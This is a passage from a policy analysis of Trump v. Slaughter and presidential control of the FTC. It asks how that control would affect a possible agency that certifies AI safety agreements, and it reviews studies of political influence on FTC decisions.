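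That undermines Sutherland's explanation, but not necessarily the rule. In *Morrison*, the Court applied a different test. It upheld removal protection for a prosecutor, whose work is plainly executive, because the protection did not stop the president from doing the job the Constitution assigns. Sotomayor would have kept that test. She also reminded Roberts of his opinion in *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), which struck down removal protection for an agency with a single director. In a part of that opinion joined by Justices Samuel Alito and Brett Kavanaugh, Roberts suggested that Congress could solve the problem by turning the agency into a commission with several members. Six years later, all three voted to end removal protection at the FTC, which had been the model for that solution.

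Roberts next listed what the FTC does today under about 80 statutes. It writes rules with the force of law, such as those on how websites obtain parents' consent. It investigates companies and judges some cases itself. It sues in federal court, where it won a $2.5 billion judgment against Amazon in 2025. Roberts called all of these powers executive and concluded that the case was not close.

Sotomayor objected that the FTC of 1935 could already investigate, make rules and bring cases. If Congress had later given it too much power, she argued, the Court could strike down the added powers and leave the commissioners protected from removal. But the majority's rule does not depend on how many powers an agency has. Roberts thought the FTC was using executive power even in 1935, so cutting it back to its original powers would not have saved Slaughter's job. For the same reason, Congress could not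 protect the heads of an AI certifier from removal by the president merely by limiting the agency to a few powers.

The Court also had to decide whether to keep an old precedent that others had relied on. Sotomayor called the ruling a "bait and switch," because Congress had given these agencies powers for 90 years on the understanding that presidents could not fully control them. Roberts replied that Congress cannot acquire a right to the president's power by relying on a mistake. He added, quoting a 2001 article by Kagan, then a law professor, that independent agencies had never been free of politics but had depended more on Congress.

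The dispute over history reflects a disagreement about accountability. Roberts wanted voters to know whom to blame when an agency acts badly. Sotomayor answered that presidents already had plenty of influence because they choose the chair and shape the budget, and that the FTC's priorities had changed with each administration. She thought removal protection mattered because it made it harder for presidents to use an agency to reward friends and punish enemies.

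Roberts's principle applies to every officer who uses executive power, including one who is always outvoted. It therefore rules out a compromise in which the president could dismiss three of the five commissioners at will, and so control the majority, while two protected members could still read the files and dissent.

### Gorsuch's warning

Justice Neil Gorsuch joined the majority but wrote separately about the ruling's consequences. He argued that Congress had let independent agencies enforce laws, make rules that work like statutes, and decide disputes that belong in court. All of those powers now pass to the president. Gorsuch imagined a business out of favor with the White House that escapes one agency's investigation, then learns that the FTC has declared one of its usual practices unlawful.

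Justice Gorsuch doubted that Congress could easily take back the powers it had given agencies. Congress granted them by simple majorities, but a president would probably veto a bill to withdraw them, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Gorsuch therefore wanted the courts to enforce the nondelegation doctrine more strictly. Under that doctrine, Congress may leave details to an agency but may not hand over its power to make law.

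The Court struck down the industry codes of 1933 because Congress had given Roosevelt almost no standard to apply when he approved them. A law that let the FTC exempt any AI safety agreement "in the public interest," with the president in control of the FTC, would invite comparison with those codes. The risk is modest for now, because Gorsuch wrote only for himself and the Court had rejected a nondelegation challenge in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* a year earlier. Even so, the law would be safer if Congress defined the risks that justify an agreement and the limits on what companies may restrict.

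If Congress passed a certification law after June 2026, it would also know that presidents control the FTC. Gorsuch asked whether Congress would have given the agency so much power had it known that presidents would control it, and his question would not apply to the new law.

### What the Court left open

The majority did not define the outer limits of executive power. Five justices agreed to leave several questions for later. Justice Clarence Thomas joined the rest of the opinion but not that part.

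Some bodies that Congress creates have no executive power. Roberts gave the examples of the Boy Scouts and Georgetown University, which both have federal charters. He also cited an earlier case suggesting that a body that only investigates and informs may be helping Congress, and said that Congress may still set up independent agencies for that purpose. The Court left open the status of specialized tribunals such as the Tax Court, whose judges lack the life tenure that Article III of the Constitution gives ordinary federal judges. It also did not rule on functions that officials outside the executive branch have traditionally performed, and gave the Federal Reserve as a possible example.

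The Court ruled the same day on an attempted removal at the Federal Reserve. In August 2025, Trump had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a member of its Board of Governors, over an allegation of mortgage fraud that predated her appointment. The law allows the president to remove a governor only "for cause." In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), Roberts, Kavanaugh and the three *Slaughter* dissenters voted to keep Cook in office while her lawsuit continues. They held that the president had not given her proper notice of the evidence or a chance to answer it, but they did not decide whether he could eventually dismiss her.

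The justices decided that Congress may protect the Federal Reserve's governors from removal. Chief Justice Roberts relied on the precedent of the First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816. Private stockholders chose 20 of the Second Bank's 25 directors, and the president could dismiss only the other five. In Roberts's view, the founding generation deliberately kept control of the money supply away from politicians, and the Federal Reserve continues that tradition.

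The government had not challenged the constitutionality of Cook's protection. Justice Amy Coney Barrett complained in dissent that the Court had settled the issue in a few paragraphs despite a "serious tension" with *Slaughter*, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). The tension arises because the Federal Reserve, like the FTC, regulates private firms and can seek penalties from them. Sotomayor asked how many such duties Congress could add before the historical exception no longer applied.

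The two decisions are consistent about how the threat of removal affects officials. In *Cook*, Roberts wrote that if any alleged misstep could serve as a pretext for removal, a Federal Reserve governor would know it and take it into account when deciding "what to say and how to vote." Hovenkamp made the same point about FTC commissioners. Roberts considered that pressure harmful at the Federal Reserve but constitutionally required at the FTC.

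The Congressional Research Service describes the Federal Reserve as the only exception so far and suggests that the Court may look for founding-era parallels when it considers other exceptions. An antitrust certifier would struggle to find a parallel, because Congress did not pass the Sherman Act until 1890.

### Would certifying an agreement be executive power?

Under the majority's test, an agency uses executive power when it carries out a congressional mandate "against private parties." A certificate could fit that phrase even though it benefits the applicants, because customers harmed by a joint delay would lose their right to sue. State attorneys general would also lose theirs if Congress extended the exemption to state law.

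Certification would very probably also count as an executive power, because the certifier would interpret a statute, apply it to named companies and issue a decision with legal force. The Supreme Court has described interpreting a law in order to carry it out as the essence of executing it, and Roberts counted the FTC's in-house judging of cases among its executive powers.

The answer makes no practical difference for the FTC, because its commissioners already use other executive powers, and the president's right to dismiss them still applies when they vote on an exemption.

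The argument for removal protection would be slightly stronger for a new body that only certified agreements. In *Wiener v. United States* (1958), the Court protected a member of the War Claims Commission, which only judged compensation claims by people imprisoned or interned during the Second World War. Roberts distinguished that commission from the FTC without expressly overruling the decision. Supporters of an AI certifier could say that it, too, would only hear evidence and rule on applications.

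The comparison between an AI certifier and the War Claims Commission is weak. *Wiener* relied on the reasoning of *Humphrey's Executor*, which the Court has now rejected. The commission decided claims for past losses, while an AI certifier would predict dangers and decide how much competition the country should give up to avoid them. It would also have to check that companies kept to their agreements and revoke certificates when they did not, which looks much more like enforcement. Congress could make the certifier more like a court by removing those tasks, but the certifier would then depend on the companies' own accounts of their conduct.

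An expert panel that only advised Congress could probably keep its removal protection. Its advice would not exempt anyone.

### What removal protection did, in numbers

The FTC's five commissioners serve seven-year terms, so about three terms end during a four-year presidency (4 × 5 ÷ 7 = 2.9). If no two terms end in the same year, the exact number is two, three or four, depending on when the president takes office. Resignations create additional vacancies.

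Only some of these vacancies are in seats held by the other party. If two of the five commissioners belong to the opposition, an average of 2 × 4 ÷ 7, or about 1.1, of their seven-year terms will end during a four-year presidency. With at-will removal, the president can empty both seats in a day, as Trump did in March 2025.

Removal protection seldom kept a new president from gaining a majority on the Commission for long, because the outgoing chair usually resigned. In 2025 the Commission was split two to two, and Trump needed only the Senate's approval of his pending nominee to gain a three-to-two majority. The dismissals removed the minority but were unnecessary for control of the Commission's votes. Slaughter, whom the Senate had confirmed for a second term in 2024, could otherwise have expected to remain in office after Trump's term ended.

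The FTC Act also lets a commissioner whose term has ended stay until a successor takes over. While removal protection lasted, this made it harder for a president to remove minority commissioners by waiting out their terms, because refusing to nominate anyone from the other party could keep the incumbent in the seat. The president can now dismiss that commissioner without nominating a replacement.

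### The rules that remain

The Court struck down only the limit on removal and left the rest of the statute in force, as it has usually done when it found such a limit unconstitutional. The FTC therefore keeps its powers and the other rules about its structure, though a president can get around most of those rules.

| Rule | Where it comes from | How a president can get around it |
|---|---|---|
| No more than three commissioners from one party | FTC Act | Leave the other seats empty |
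| Seven-year terms | FTC Act | Dismiss a commissioner early |
| Senate confirmation | Constitution | Nominate nobody |
| Quorum, the number of members needed to act | The FTC Act sets no minimum | Run the Commission with whoever remains |
| Job protection for staff | Civil service laws | Reclassify posts as policy-making |

Senate confirmation is the most secure of these rules because it rests on the Constitution. The Senate can refuse to confirm someone it considers a mere loyalist, and it might demand a nominee from the other party in return for its votes. But it cannot stop the president from dismissing a commissioner, and a president who already has a majority on the Commission may not need anything more from the Senate.

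A quorum rule could give the Senate more leverage. If the FTC needed four members to act, a president who emptied two seats would leave it unable to act. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's power to set general procedures for agencies. But the FTC Act lets the remaining commissioners use all of the Commission's powers despite vacancies, so the FTC was still operating with two members when the Court ruled.

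Most FTC lawyers and economists still have civil service protection. This would matter if the FTC became a certifier, because these staff would write the first analysis of any agreement. The protection does not cover confidential or policy-making positions, and Gorsuch pointed out that a 2026 rule extends this exclusion to "tens of thousands" more federal posts.

The Court did not say whether its reasoning also applies to officials below the commissioners. An 1886 precedent allows Congress to protect inferior officers, who work under an agency's head, from removal. Sotomayor noted that these officers also use some executive power, and that Roberts had quoted Madison on a chain of dependence running from the president to "the lowest officers." At oral argument, the government did not deny that its logic extended to inferior officers. A staff analyst who advised against a certificate that the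 White House wanted is safer from dismissal than a commissioner who voted against it, but less safe than before the ruling.

The party limit is still law, but it was always weaker than the FTC's reputation suggested because it reserves no seats for the other party. A commission with three Republicans and two vacancies complies with it, and so would one with three Republicans and two independents who share their views. The usual three-to-two split depended on presidents filling the seats and not being able to remove commissioners easily.

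Many agencies have had party-balance requirements without formal removal protection. The Washington Times (2025) cites a 2018 article by the law professors Daniel Hemel and Brian Feinstein, who counted 23 agencies with such requirements and found removal protection at only 11 of them. Gorsuch noted that the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Election Commission had generally remained independent without formal protection. Custom evidently helped keep them independent, which is close to what Chilson means by leadership restraint.

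The party limit may be open to challenge. If commissioners are the president's assistants, a president could argue that Congress may not reject a fourth trusted assistant because of party membership. Roberts wrote that neither Congress nor the courts may "saddle" a president with people "with whom he cannot work." Defenders of the limit could reply that it does not force anyone on the president, who can leave a seat empty or dismiss its occupant. Congress has also long set qualifications for the offices it creates. None of the litigants asked the Court to rule on the question in *Slaughter*, and William Kovacic, a former FTC commissioner, told The Washington Times in March 2025 that Trump had not challenged such rules in court.

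That dispute could affect companies whose agreements the FTC certifies. If the Senate confirmed a fourth commissioner from the president's party, who then cast the deciding vote for an AI safety agreement, customers could argue that the certificate was invalid. The companies would then have to defend the appointment as well as the agreement.

Striking down the party limit would have a limited effect on the commission's votes, because a president can already control every vote by seating three allies and leaving the other two seats empty. The limit can restore minority-party members only if the president is willing to appoint them. According to The Washington Times (2025), Trump's press secretary answered "No" when asked in March 2025 whether he would name Democrats to such commissions.

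## Evidence on political influence over the FTC before 2025

Until 2025 the FTC had both removal protection and the party limit. The end of removal protection is a large loss for a future certifier if those rules kept politics out of the FTC's decisions, and a smaller one if politicians swayed the commissioners anyway.

The Congress that created the FTC meant to insulate it from the president but not from Congress. *The Federal Trade Commission as an Independent Agency* (Kovacic and Winerman, 2015) traces this intention to the debates before the 1914 act. Senator Francis Newlands, later the act's main Senate sponsor, had called for an enforcement body that would be "the servant of Congress." Senator Albert Cummins reassured colleagues that Congress could abolish a commission that betrayed the public. Later senators often reminded nominees of this at confirmation hearings. Jon Leibowitz, who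 chaired the FTC under President Obama, told Fox News in 2010 that "we will do anything that Congress tells us to do."

Such remarks may be partly courtesy, because Congress approves the FTC's budget. The Commission's response when its overseers changed is better evidence.

### The Senate subcommittee and the choice of cases

By the late 1970s critics were calling the FTC a runaway agency. It had sued the largest oil companies and cereal makers, and it was trying to restrict advertising aimed at children. In 1979 senators attacked it at public hearings, and over the next two years Congress halted the advertising proceeding and curbed the Commission's powers. The popular explanation was that Congress had failed to supervise the FTC and stepped in when it finally noticed what the agency was doing.

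Weingast and Moran (1983), in *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?*, tested that explanation against the theory that Congress had been in control. Congress rarely held hearings on the FTC, which is consistent with both theories. Congress may have neglected the agency, or the agency may have done what its overseers wanted because it expected punishment for straying. Weingast and Moran therefore looked at which cases the FTC brought.

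Their summary for a general audience, *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy*, explains the method. They measured senators' views with ratings from Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal group that scores legislators from 0 to 100. These ratings alone predicted 82% of senators' votes on FTC issues. They then compared the ratings of the Senate subcommittee that oversaw the FTC with the Commission's cases from 1964 to 1976. When the subcommittee was more liberal, the FTC brought a larger share of its cases under the Truth in Lending Act, a consumer credit law, and a smaller share under the Robinson-Patman Act, an older law that protects small businesses.

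In 1977, after the 1976 election, only two of the subcommittee's six members had served on it the year before. Its average rating fell from 57 in 1977 to 26 in 1979, while the average for the whole Senate fell only from 46 to 38. The FTC had many proceedings under way that it could not quickly drop, and its new chairman, Michael Pertschuk, had been chief of staff of the Senate Commerce Committee during the activist years. On this account, the FTC was still following the old subcommittee when the new one began to punish it in 1979, and had not escaped congressional control.

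The study supports congressional influence better than presidential influence, because Republicans held the White House from 1969 until January 1977, while the FTC was becoming more active on behalf of consumers under a Democratic subcommittee. But the FTC also faced pressure from outside Congress. In 1969 the consumer advocate Ralph Nader sponsored a harsh critique of the agency, and an American Bar Association panel published another, so the commissioners might have changed course without prompting from senators. New laws also change the mix of cases. For example, the FTC could not have brought a Truth in Lending case before Congress passed that act in 1968.

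Timothy Muris, who later chaired the FTC, criticized Weingast and Moran's study in *Regulatory Policymaking at the Federal Trade Commission* (1986), and they published a reply. Their evidence shows that the FTC's priorities shifted with the subcommittee's views, but not that a senator ever changed the result of a particular case, which is what a company seeking a certificate would care about.

### Political pressure in merger reviews

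Merger reviews resemble certification more closely. Companies planning a large merger must notify the antitrust agencies, which decide whether to object. Researchers can therefore also study the deals that the agencies let through.

Economists with access to the FTC's merger work have found political influence more than once. Coate, Higgins and McChesney (1990) concluded in *Bureaucracy and Politics in FTC Merger Challenges* that the decision to oppose a merger depended on political considerations as well as the facts of the case. When McChesney made a similar argument at a 1999 symposium, two FTC officials, Baer and Balto (1999), replied that politics does not improperly influence enforcement decisions. They had inside knowledge of the agency but were also defending their own work. The two sides could still partly agree, because Baer and Balto denied only improper influence, and few people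 object when an election changes how strict merger policy is in general.

*A Test of Political Control of the Bureaucracy* (Coate 2002) compares the president's influence over the FTC with that of Congress, using mergers the agency reviewed between 1983 and 2000. The results fit a model in which the president sets the agenda but can only choose policies that Congress will accept. For example, a president who wants fewer merger challenges gets them only if Congress accepts the change. A new president or a new Congress could therefore change merger policy, but did not always do so.

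Kovacic and Winerman argue that political insulation should matter most when the FTC acts as a judge. In an FTC working paper, Malcolm Coate and Andrew Kleit studied the Commission's rulings in merger cases that had already gone through a full trial before one of its own judges. They found that both the legal merits and institutional factors affected the rulings, so commissioners with removal protection were not deciding on the law alone. However, institutional factors do not necessarily involve direct pressure from politicians.

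The most detailed study is *Political Influence and Merger Antitrust Reviews* (Mehta, Srinivasan and Zhao, 2017), which examines whether companies do better in merger reviews when their own members of Congress oversee the antitrust agencies. It covers 1,013 mergers between public American companies from 1998 to 2010. It matches each company's headquarters to its senators and representative, then counts the years they had served on the House or Senate Judiciary Committee.

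The agencies approved 479 of the mergers early and another 480 later without conditions. They imposed conditions on 48 and tried to block six. The effects were concentrated among mergers likely to reduce competition. For those, a one-standard-deviation increase in the seniority of the buyer's representatives was associated with a 12.1% higher probability of early approval and a review that was 4.2%, or about six days, shorter.

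Merger targets generally faced slower reviews and more obstacles if senior politicians represented them. But although reviews of hostile takeovers were slower for these targets, reviews of friendly mergers were quicker. The politicians therefore seem to have helped companies get the result they wanted, whether that was approval or delay.

Mehta and colleagues then checked whether something else could explain the pattern. They found that when membership of the Judiciary Committees changed for reasons unrelated to the mergers, the treatment of local companies changed too. Seniority on powerful committees that had nothing to do with antitrust made no difference. The published version, *The Politics of M&A Antitrust* (2020), reaches the same overall conclusion. Mehta told ProMarket (2017) that the results were consistent across the House and Senate committees.

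The study still has limits that matter for the FTC. Nearly 95% of the mergers won approval without conditions, so the results concern the speed of approval more than the few deals the agencies opposed. The data also exclude mergers that companies abandoned before the review ended, perhaps after officials privately warned them.

Most importantly, the researchers could not separate the FTC's merger reviews from the Justice Department's, because the agencies do not have to disclose which of them reviewed a merger. Their results therefore cannot show whether removal protection made the FTC more or less vulnerable to political influence than the department's Antitrust Division, whose head never had that protection.

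San Francisco developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic would count as represented under this measure, because both California senators sit on the Senate Judiciary Committee. But neither has served there long, and the study found that seniority mattered.

### How quickly presidents gained a majority

Presidents had slower ways to influence the FTC. Until 1950 the commissioners chose their own chair, who had few extra powers. A reorganization that year let the president choose the chair and gave the chair more authority. Kovacic and Winerman think this seriously compromised the Commission's independence, although the chair still needed a majority to win a vote.

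Devins and Lewis (2008), in *Not-So-Independent Agencies*, measured how long presidents waited for a majority from their own party on 12 commissions, including the FTC, from Warren Harding's presidency to George W. Bush's. Presidents who succeeded someone from their own party had a majority within one or two months on average. After a change of party, it took 13 to 14 months. Presidents needed an average of 26 months to appoint most of a commission's members themselves.

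Presidents waited longer for party majorities as the parties moved further apart. Bill Clinton and George W. Bush, who each replaced a president of the other party, needed an average of 20 months to gain them. The Senate had become slower to confirm nominees, and commissioners from the opposition party were more likely to stay for their full terms. Opposition commissioners left about four months early on average, compared with 11 months for members of the president's party.

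Devins and Lewis expected frequent resignations to give presidents quick control, but found otherwise. They also argue that a partisan majority became more useful to presidents over time. In the 1960s a Republican president could appoint a Republican who disagreed with much of the party's program. By the 2000s a commissioner's party predicted their views much better, so a three-to-two majority was more likely to vote as the president wanted.

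These averages cover many agencies and do not show how the FTC decided any case. Some seats were also vacant, so a president without a majority did not always face an opposing majority. Still, removal protection apparently gave companies a year or more in which a new president could not count on the votes to reverse an earlier commission's decisions. A year could be long enough for a developer in the middle of a joint pause to complete it.

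Policy could change sharply once a president had a majority on the commission. In *Anti-Monopoly Antitrust Enforcement*, Moss (2026) uses evidence from the Biden years to argue that swings in antitrust ideology harm enforcement. Moss's leading example of Biden's appointees testing the limits of the law is the FTC's attempt to ban most non-compete clauses, which stop workers from joining a rival. The commissioners who adopted that rule had removal protection.

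The Justice Department often moved in the same direction as the FTC. Edwards describes how it joined the FTC in suspending early approvals of mergers two weeks after Biden's inauguration. One joint decision is not enough to establish how similar the two agencies were, but it shows that a commission with removal protection and a division without it could respond to a new administration at the same time.

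### Who filled the other party's seats

The party limit would have done little if presidents had filled the remaining seats with allies from the other party. According to a 1976 report for the Senate Commerce Committee that criticized the practice, presidents of both parties had done this at the FTC and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC).

Feinstein and Hemel (2018), in *Partisan Balance with Bite*, tested whether this was still true by looking at people appointed between 1979 and 2014 to 23 agencies with party limits, including the FTC. They could estimate the political views of 578 of the 722 appointees from personal campaign donations, on a scale from −2 for the most liberal donors to 2 for the most conservative. The last column shows how far apart the two groups of appointees were on average.

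| President | Average score, president's own party | Average score, other party | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carter | −0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Reagan | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| George H. W. Bush | 0.8 | −0.2 | 1.0 |
| Clinton | −0.9 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| George W. Bush | 0.9 | −0.8 | 1.7 |
| Obama | −1.0 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

Reagan's Democratic appointees were centrists on average, while George W. Bush's were clearly liberal. From 2000 onward, appointees from each party had much the same views whether a Democratic or a Republican president had appointed them.

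The two pairs of researchers explain this differently. Devins and Lewis stress bargaining in the Senate, where the opposition party can delay the president's nominees until it gets a loyal member of its own. Feinstein and Hemel think presidents ran out of liberal Republicans and conservative Democrats to appoint. They reason that if Senate bargaining were the main cause, the gap should have been widest when the opposition controlled the Senate, but they found no such pattern.

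The disagreement matters for the future of the party limit. If Feinstein and Hemel are right, any Democrat a Republican president chose for the FTC would probably be a real opponent, even without pressure from the Senate. But a president can still leave the seat empty.

Donations are an imperfect measure of views, since people sometimes give money to gain access. But Feinstein and Hemel cite research suggesting that most individual donors give to candidates they agree with, and giving for access alone seems unlikely to have widened the gap so steadily. A bigger limitation is that they measured commissioners' views rather than their decisions.

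### What votes can and cannot show

There is little direct evidence on how often FTC commissioners split by party. The closest comparison comes from the FCC. Feinstein and Hemel cite a 2007 study by Daniel Ho, which found that an FCC commissioner's party strongly predicted their votes, even after accounting for which president appointed them.

The FCC's statute, unlike the FTC's, contained no explicit removal protection, so Ho's result is further evidence that custom also protected minority members. But the FCC regulates broadcasting, and Democrats and Republicans may disagree about broadcasting more often than about ordinary mergers.

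Even a complete count of FTC votes would be hard to interpret, because the same count could reflect different levels of minority influence. Suppose the commissioners agreed in 90 of 100 cases. Those 90 cases might have been easy, or the majority might have softened its position to win over the minority. The majority might also have dropped other cases because it expected an embarrassing dissent. The minority would have had no influence in the first situation and considerable influence in the other two.

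The non-compete rule shows more clearly what dissent can do. The FTC adopted it in April 2024 by three votes to two. Both Republican commissioners dissented, arguing among other things that Congress had not given the agency the power to issue such a rule. In August a federal judge in Texas set it aside, partly on that ground. The employers who sued would surely have made the argument anyway, so the dissents may not have changed the result. But they put the rule's weakness on the public record, in the words of commissioners who had voted on it.

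Commissioners' votes do not show all political influence on the FTC. If staff close an investigation because they expect trouble from a powerful senator, the commissioners may have nothing to vote on. Mehta and colleagues criticize earlier research on the FTC, including Weingast and Moran's, because it could not observe cases that the agency never investigated. Kovacic and Winerman note that courts do not review the FTC's decisions not to prosecute or its settlements in administrative cases.

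The FTC did not grant antitrust exemptions before 2025, so no study of that period could examine how it handled them. Merger approval is a useful comparison, since it also favors companies that want to compete less. But an exemption would protect companies more fully than merger approval, and Kovacic and Winerman expect political pressure to grow with an agency's powers. The existing estimates of political influence may therefore be too low for a certifier. They could instead be too high if Congress required a public vote and written reasons for every certificate, which most of the mergers in the sample did not receive.

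### Congress, the president and the value of dissent

The FTC was partly insulated from the president. Presidents could not dismiss a commissioner over a vote, and after a change of party they usually waited a year or more for a majority. But they chose the chair at once, and the FTC was not among the agencies that Feinstein and Hemel list as free to send their budgets to Congress without White House review. This evidence can also be read as showing that the FTC was exposed to Congress, which fits the Supreme Court's remark in *Slaughter* that independent agencies had depended more on Congress.

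The second half has more support, especially from the 1970s. But Congress influences agencies through budgets, hearings and new laws, which don't depend on removal protection and which it can also use against the Justice Department. Without removal protection, commissioners therefore still face pressure from Congress, as well as from a president who can now dismiss them.

Devins (2026) argues in *The Executive's Takeover of Independent Agencies* that Congress had also given up much of its own control over the agencies before 2025. Power moved from committees, where members of both parties often worked together, to party leaders, who gain from partisan conflict. Devins concludes that politics has mattered more than the design of agencies or the Court's rulings on removal. If so, the subcommittee influence that Weingast and Moran found is a poor guide to who would pressure an AI certifier today.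 When one party holds both the White House and Congress, its leaders may have little reason to resist the president on a commissioner's behalf.

Another reading is that bipartisan membership mattered mainly because the minority could see what the majority was doing and tell others. Feinstein and Hemel describe one such theory, in which minority commissioners alert legislators when an agency strays from what Congress wants. Their findings make it more plausible for recent decades. A centrist Democrat chosen by Reagan might have seen little to object to, while the liberal Democrats of the Bush years had reason to look for mistakes.

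This reading explains how commissioners who were nearly always outvoted could still be useful, but nobody has shown how often their dissents changed an FTC decision. The main support for it is that minority members increasingly had both a reason to object and access to the agency's files.

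## How the FTC has acted under presidential control since 2025

Since President Trump removed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, the remaining commissioners have worked under the threat of dismissal. Their conduct is the closest available evidence of how a certifier under presidential control would behave.

Much of the FTC's conduct since 2025 has more than one explanation. The White House ordered some of the agency's actions in writing. Others suited the president or his allies, but no order for them is publicly known. In several cases the commissioners followed views they had already held under President Biden.

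| Date | Event | Evidence of White House direction |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Executive Order 14215 places independent agencies under White House supervision | Written order |
| April 2025 | The FTC takes Meta to trial over a case filed in 2020 | None known |
| May 2025 | The FTC demands documents from Media Matters, a critic of Elon Musk's company X | None known, though Musk was then a close ally of the president |
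| July 2025 | The AI Action Plan calls for a review of FTC actions that burden AI | Written instruction |
| September 2025 | The FTC stops defending its ban on non-compete clauses | None known, and Ferguson had voted against the ban in 2024 |
| December 2025 | The FTC cancels its order against the AI company Rytr | Written instruction, but Ferguson had also voted against the order in 2024 |
| July 2026 | The FTC proposes a policy statement against some state AI laws | Written order |
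| Summer 2026 | The FTC begins investigating AI developers | None known |
| October 2026 | Ferguson joins the leadership of a White House AI task force | Presidential appointment |

### Supervision by executive order

Trump signed Executive Order 14215, *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies*, on February 18, 2025, a month before he dismissed the Democratic commissioners. The order announces a policy of "Presidential supervision and control of the entire executive branch" and requires independent agencies to submit significant regulatory actions to the White House for review. The White House's fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Reins in Independent Agencies* (2025), exempts monetary policy but not the FTC. According to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Issues Executive Order Asserting Greater Control Over Independent Agencies* (2025), the agencies must also align their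 spending, priorities and legal interpretations with the White House.

The review requirement might not apply to individual certificates. White House review normally covers rules, and a decision about one agreement between named companies is not usually a rule. The FTC would have to submit its regulations on how companies apply and what they must prove, but it could probably decide each application without sending it to the White House first.

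The order's section on legal interpretation would affect every application, because it makes the opinions of the president and the attorney general on questions of law binding on everyone who works in the executive branch. Suppose Congress let the FTC certify agreements that respond to a "serious danger," and the attorney general concluded that a model's ability to improve itself was not one. The FTC could not officially take the opposite view, even if all its commissioners disagreed with the attorney general. A commissioner might still publish a dissent, because the order restricts only positions taken on behalf of the United States.

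Crowell & Moring's *Declaration of No Independence* (2025) predicted two days after the order was signed that it would effectively end the political and policy independence of the FTC and similar agencies if it survived. That was less certain then, because a commissioner who ignored the order could have relied on *Humphrey's Executor* to keep the job. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president has been able to enforce the order by dismissing commissioners who ignore it.

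### The Rytr order

The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a review of every FTC investigation begun under Biden, to make sure none relied on legal theories that "unduly burden AI innovation." It also called for a review of the agency's past orders and settlements, and for the FTC to change or cancel any that imposed such a burden.

In December 2025 the FTC canceled its order against Rytr, a company that sells an AI writing assistant. One feature produced detailed customer reviews from a few words of input. The Biden-era Commission had accused Rytr of giving subscribers the means to deceive people with fake reviews, and the company had agreed to stop offering the feature. In canceling the order, the FTC cited the Action Plan and concluded that the original complaint had not described a violation of the law.

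Ferguson would probably have wanted to cancel the Rytr order without any instruction, even though the cancellation looks like obedience. He and Melissa Holyoak both voted against the case in 2024, before Trump returned to office. Ferguson argued then that a general writing tool does not become illegal because somebody might misuse it. The Action Plan may still have determined when the FTC canceled the order.

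The FTC also stopped defending its ban on non-compete clauses in court in September 2025. Ferguson had dissented from that rule too. Slaughter, who was briefly back in office under a court order, cast the only vote against dropping the appeal. Any new majority might have made both decisions even if commissioners had still been protected from removal.

More important for AI developers, the Rytr order lasted only about 12 months, while FTC orders of this kind normally run for 20 years. If a certificate were as easy to cancel, companies could not count on it beyond the next change in the Commission's majority.

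The Action Plan did not lead the FTC to abandon AI enforcement. In a comment on the agency's later policy proposal, Sayyed (2026) lists recent cases over false claims about AI products' capabilities, including those against DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer," and the security-scanner company Evolv Technologies. The Commission under Biden started both cases, and Ferguson's Commission completed the DoNotPay settlement in February 2025. Two months later, it brought a new case against Workado, which had advertised its AI-text detector as 98% accurate. The FTC said independent testing found it 53% accurate.

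### The statement on state AI laws

The clearest example of presidential direction is Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed in December 2025. It directed the FTC to explain how its ban on deceptive practices applies when a state law requires developers to change their models' outputs. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) notes that the resulting proposal differs from the agency's earlier AI work, which mostly concerned exaggerated claims about products.

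The FTC released its proposed statement on July 1, 2026, two days after the Supreme Court's ruling. According to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026), the commissioners approved the nine-page statement 2–0. Its main claim, according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), is that a company may violate federal law if it secretly steers a model toward an ideological or other goal instead of what users ask for or reasonably expect.

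The Commission applied this reasoning to state law, pointing to Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, which aims to prevent discrimination by AI systems. It argued that the act appears to force companies to alter their models' output. If federal law forbids the alteration and state law requires it, a company cannot obey both, and federal law prevails. The FTC described such a state law as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme."

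That argument is incomplete. Federal law forbids deception, so a company may be able to comply with both laws by telling its users how it has adjusted a model. And a court, not the FTC, would decide whether the two laws conflict.

Most of the objections went further. The ACLU (2026) called the proposal a thinly veiled attempt to override state regulation and said it raised serious free speech problems. The EFF (2026), a digital rights group that commented with others, argued that the FTC had exceeded its authority, and warned that the statement's vagueness and its origin in a presidential order would make it easier for officials to pressure AI companies informally. Sayyed was more sympathetic and agreed with the Commission that AI products are not exempt from the ban on deception.

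Public comments closed on July 31, and the FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version since.

The White House dictated the subject of this statement and much of its conclusion. Ferguson said that public comments would help produce a policy that "advances President Donald Trump's goal of expanding America's global dominance in artificial intelligence." A certifier that started from this goal would find it hard to approve a slowdown by the leading American developers, whatever the evidence of danger.

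The episode also shows that presidential direction can be slow to take effect. The order gave the FTC 90 days, and according to Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (2026), the agency missed the deadline by almost four months. During the delay, Colorado repealed and rewrote its law, and some observers assumed that the FTC and the White House had quietly dropped the idea. The commissioners may have had doubts or just been busy. The president was asking for a general statement, however, and nobody has shown that the White House has told the FTC how to decide a case about a particular AI company.

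### Two commissioners and a nominee

No Democrat has sat on the Commission since the courts let Slaughter's removal take effect in September 2025. Holyoak left that autumn to become a federal prosecutor in Utah, so only two Republicans remained, Ferguson and Mark Meador. Trump has left the Democratic seats vacant (Michigan Public, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026).

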